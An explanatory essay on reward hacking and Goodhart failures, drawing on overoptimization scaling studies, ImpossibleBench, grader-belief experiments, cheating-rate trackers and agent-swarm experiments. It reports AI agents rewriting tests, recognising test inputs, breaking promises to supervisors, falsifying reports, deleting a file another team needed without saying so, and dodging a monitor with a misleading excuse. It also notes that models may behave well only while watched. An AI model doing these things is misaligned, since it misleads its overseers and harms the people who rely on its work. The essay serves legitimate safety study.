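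MIRI's order plausibly ends with extremal and adversarial failure, since both are hard to observe under weak optimization. But MIRI gives no reason for placing causal failure before extremal failure, and no experiments for any part of the order. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose that as models become more capable, they first exploit surface features such as length and flattery, then fabricate plausible reasoning, then exploit the judge's biases, and finally tamper with tests and tools. Tampering with tests is a causal failure, which MIRI places second rather than last. However, the survey sorts other people's findings by type and doesn't measure when each type begins.

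### Two meanings of "stronger"

An optimizer can become stronger because the same agent tries more candidates or trains for longer, or because a more capable agent replaces it. These two changes can have opposite effects on progress toward the goal.

Suppose the company accepts the first program that passes at least 95% of its tests. Its usual delegate writes programs that get 85% of real orders right on average, with the same spread of accuracy and test error as before. One program in 10,000 is a lookup table. About one ordinary program in 5,000 meets the threshold, so the delegate has to write thousands, and 5,000 programs have a 39% chance of including a lookup table. A more capable delegate, whose programs average 95%, meets the threshold with about half of them. The chance of a lookup table among its first two programs is 0.02%.

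The company is safer with the second delegate, which is more capable but has optimized less. That advantage shrinks if the company keeps raising the threshold, or if the better programmer is also more inclined to write lookup tables.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when one agent optimizes more. It examined how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before true quality falls. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the score from a reward model with six billion parameters replaced them as the goal.

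This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, while tracking the gold model's scores for its answers.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

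best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α mostly determines the early gains, and β determines how soon further optimization starts to do harm. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n raises the gold score to a peak of 1 at about n = 150. The score then falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000 and returns to zero, its starting point, at about n = 24 million.

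Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000, which is strong evidence for the formula in this setting. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work has no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use that work to calculate how many more comparisons would make a given amount of optimization safe.

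The researchers also matched their formulas to the four Goodhart failures. They attribute the difference between the proxy's early rise and α to regressional failure, and most of β to extremal failure. Independent, normally distributed errors can't make the gold score fall, so something else must cause the decline. One possible cause is that longer answers were better in the proxy's training data, but the optimized model writes answers too long for that pattern to hold.

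On this reading, regressional failure is present from the start and extremal failure dominates later, as Demski and Garrabrant would expect. The curves alone don't prove this, because independent errors with heavy tails could also make the gold score rise and fall under best-of-n, although they couldn't push it below its starting point. Causal failure would look much like regressional failure in these data. If informative answers tend to be long, the proxy may reward length itself, and selecting longer answers then adds nothing. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failure because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that the curves might stop holding for models that are.

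### Larger models against the same proxy

Gao and colleagues also replaced the language model with a more capable one, of six billion parameters, and kept the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to exploit the proxy faster, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar.

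They suggest that this kind of training may only reweight what the original model would already say, in which case a larger model would imitate people better without optimizing any harder. They compared only two model sizes, and both models could only write answers. Pan and colleagues used agents that could discover new ways of acting in a simulated world, and their larger networks sometimes failed abruptly.

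*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used as a stand-in for the goal. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so in that respect the less capable models did worse.

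### Tests that no honest program can pass

Unlike a model that only writes answers, a coding agent can often access its own scoring. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often such agents exploit their tests. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. Some tests expected one wrong value, and others required two different answers to the same question. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flawed tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

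The final collection has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software projects with many files, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. Each comes with both kinds of altered test. GPT-5, the best programmer among the eight models, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks when the tests had one wrong value and on 54% when they contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%.

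Models that were better at programming generally cheated more, but not in every model family. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The general trend is also hard to interpret because cheating takes skill, and a model that tries to cheat and fails scores zero, just as an honest one does. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which fits the idea that they must understand the code before they can exploit it.

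The set-up mattered at least as much as the model:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to flag the task for a person and stop | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
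| Option to flag the task for a person and stop | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero for all models but also made them worse at honest tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their honest performance. This worked best against agents that cheated mainly by editing the test files, since agents could still cheat in other ways.

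ImpossibleBench can detect both causal and extremal failure. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder usually rewrote the tests, which is causal failure. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote programs that recognized particular test inputs. Like the company's lookup table, these programs work only within the tested range. Other programs counted how many times a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. The benchmark can't detect regressional failure, because an honest program can't pass by luck. It also wouldn't expose an agent that behaves well until it is sure nobody is testing it.

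An impossible task may also provoke cheating that ordinary work would not. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants detectable exploits in existing terminal and coding tasks, and tests whether warnings also prevent exploits they didn't anticipate. This matters because a principal can't name every loophole in the instructions. Newer models still cheat when tested. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

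### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A delegate that pursues the goal and one that pursues the score behave alike as long as the grader rewards what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, and gave both copies the same tasks. They judged the model to be more reward-seeking the more each copy favoured what its own documents said the grader preferred.

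The experiment needs the grader and the users to want opposite things. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them, which would be treating the grader's approval as evidence of what users want. If the documents also describe users as wanting the opposite style, a model that still follows the grader is treating the grader's approval as a target.

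The team tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified that authority correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, which included reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. On neutral matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between stages, so better absorption of the documents doesn't fully explain the rise. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

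A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

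The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. The results were similar when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed such a large change. In separate tests, at both the early and late stages, the model reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. But the model's conduct came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

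The o3 run doesn't fully separate the two meanings of "stronger", because more training also makes a model more capable. A comparison using models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, helps separate them. Redwood had given two existing models extra training on coding tasks, in which both learned to edit the tests. In a simple test of coding style, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Each trained model had the same base as the model it was compared with, so the extra training is the most likely cause, although its effect varied greatly between the two.

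This method detects the motive that makes a delegate adversarial, but doesn't measure how much worse the results are by the goal. It would miss regressional and extremal failures by a model that is sincerely trying to achieve the goal. The evidence for growth during training also comes from one run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues add that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because the documents might have failed to change its beliefs.

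### Why training might spread reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies training pressures that earlier arguments described only in words. They tested it across different training pipelines and models.

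Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training. Their argument, which is verbal, is that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. A toy calculation, much simpler than Apollo's framework, shows how that growth could happen. Suppose that whenever a habit earns reward in a training step, its weight in the model's behaviour grows by 10%. After 100 steps on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has grown about 13,800-fold, and so has the general habit of working out what the grader wants. If the 100 steps are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick earns reward in only ten steps and grows 2.6-fold, while the general habit earns reward in all 100 and still grows 13,800-fold.

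Varied training also strengthens the general habit of trying to do what people want. The grader's mistakes make the two habits grow at different rates. If the grader fails to reward honest work in 5 of the 100 steps, reward-seeking grows 1.6 times as much as honest effort. After 1,000 steps with the same rate of mistakes, it has grown 117 times as much. In this simple model, a small flaw in the grader matters more the longer training lasts, as one would expect if the o3 result is typical.

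The framework is about which motives and habits training strengthens, so it is mainly relevant to causal and adversarial failure. A principal can't use it to detect a failure in a particular model or to estimate how often a finished system will cheat.

### Cheating rates in current models

The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. If capability alone drove cheating, the best models of late 2026 should cheat the most. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte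 file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports from the same tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
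| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, including some of the most capable models available. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates. So a capable model can have a low rate, but the table can't show that capability lowers the rate, because the models also differ in their training, safety work and much else. The developer doesn't fully explain the rate either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

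An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average cheating rate of 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be far more dangerous to a principal whose work resembles that one scenario.

Gray Swan's definition covers causal failures such as tampering, and harm to things the target omits, such as the other team's file. It doesn't cover honest work that scores well by luck. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them, but a model that recognizes a test could still get a low cheating rate without being trustworthy. If developers start competing to rank well on the tracker, the cheating rate will itself become a target.

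How often a model cheats on small tasks may matter beyond those tasks. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that such models will behave worse when the stakes are higher. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, which gives this worry some support.

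### The same models in different company

The cheating rate can change greatly even when the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

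Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new problems. Given an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no submissions.

Vaid changed what the agents saw, so these differences can't come from capability or training. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time could seriously underestimate cheating in a team. The experiments detect agents passing a check without doing the task, but they don't measure whether any agent has a lasting goal of its own. Passing a check this way can be a causal or extremal Goodhart failure, depending on the method.

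### Capability, training or developers' choices

The evidence is weakest for capability itself as a cause. Greater capability gives a delegate more ways to cheat, which may be why models that were better at programming cheated more on ImpossibleBench. But it also lets a delegate do the work honestly, and the newer Claude models on that benchmark and the leaders on Gray Swan's tracker are highly capable and cheat less.

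There is better evidence that more training against an imperfect grader can make results worse. Gao and colleagues showed that true quality fell as one model kept optimizing, and Højmark and colleagues found that a model became more oriented toward the grader within a single run. These comparisons are more informative than a ranking of finished products because they keep the developer and the original model the same, but they don't show that more training always makes results worse.

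Choices by developers and users can outweigh both. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% without any change to the model. Training choices seem to matter too, though the evidence from OpenAI's recent models is less conclusive. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The two tests are different, so their rates can't be compared directly, but a more capable successor evidently doesn't have to cheat more.

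A developer can also reduce the signs of cheating without reducing the cheating. Google did this accidentally when a penalty made Gemini 4 Argon mention its shortcuts less. Cheating is already difficult to detect in complex work. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in transcripts, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. One agent got past the monitor by describing its cheat as a way to preserve "backward compatibility". If agents take on harder work and monitors don't improve, the measured rate of cheating could fall while the true rate stays the same.

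### How much of the ordering survives

Gao and colleagues' curves support the claim that regressional failure comes before extremal failure, at least for reward models. The timing of causal failure depends on access, and none of the experiments supports giving it a fixed place in that order. Gao's language models could never alter their scoring, however long they trained, while an ImpossibleBench agent with permission to edit the tests could do so in its first few actions. A principal can delay causal failure by restricting access, though the failure can come sooner if the delegate finds a way around the restriction.

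The last place in the order is the hardest to test, because a capable adversary would score well on ImpossibleBench and Gray Swan's tracker as long as it thought it was being watched. Højmark and colleagues come closest to detecting one, because they change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, where a model might recognize it as a test. They are unsure how long this will work, since a more advanced model might notice that its beliefs had been altered and hide the behaviour that would expose it.
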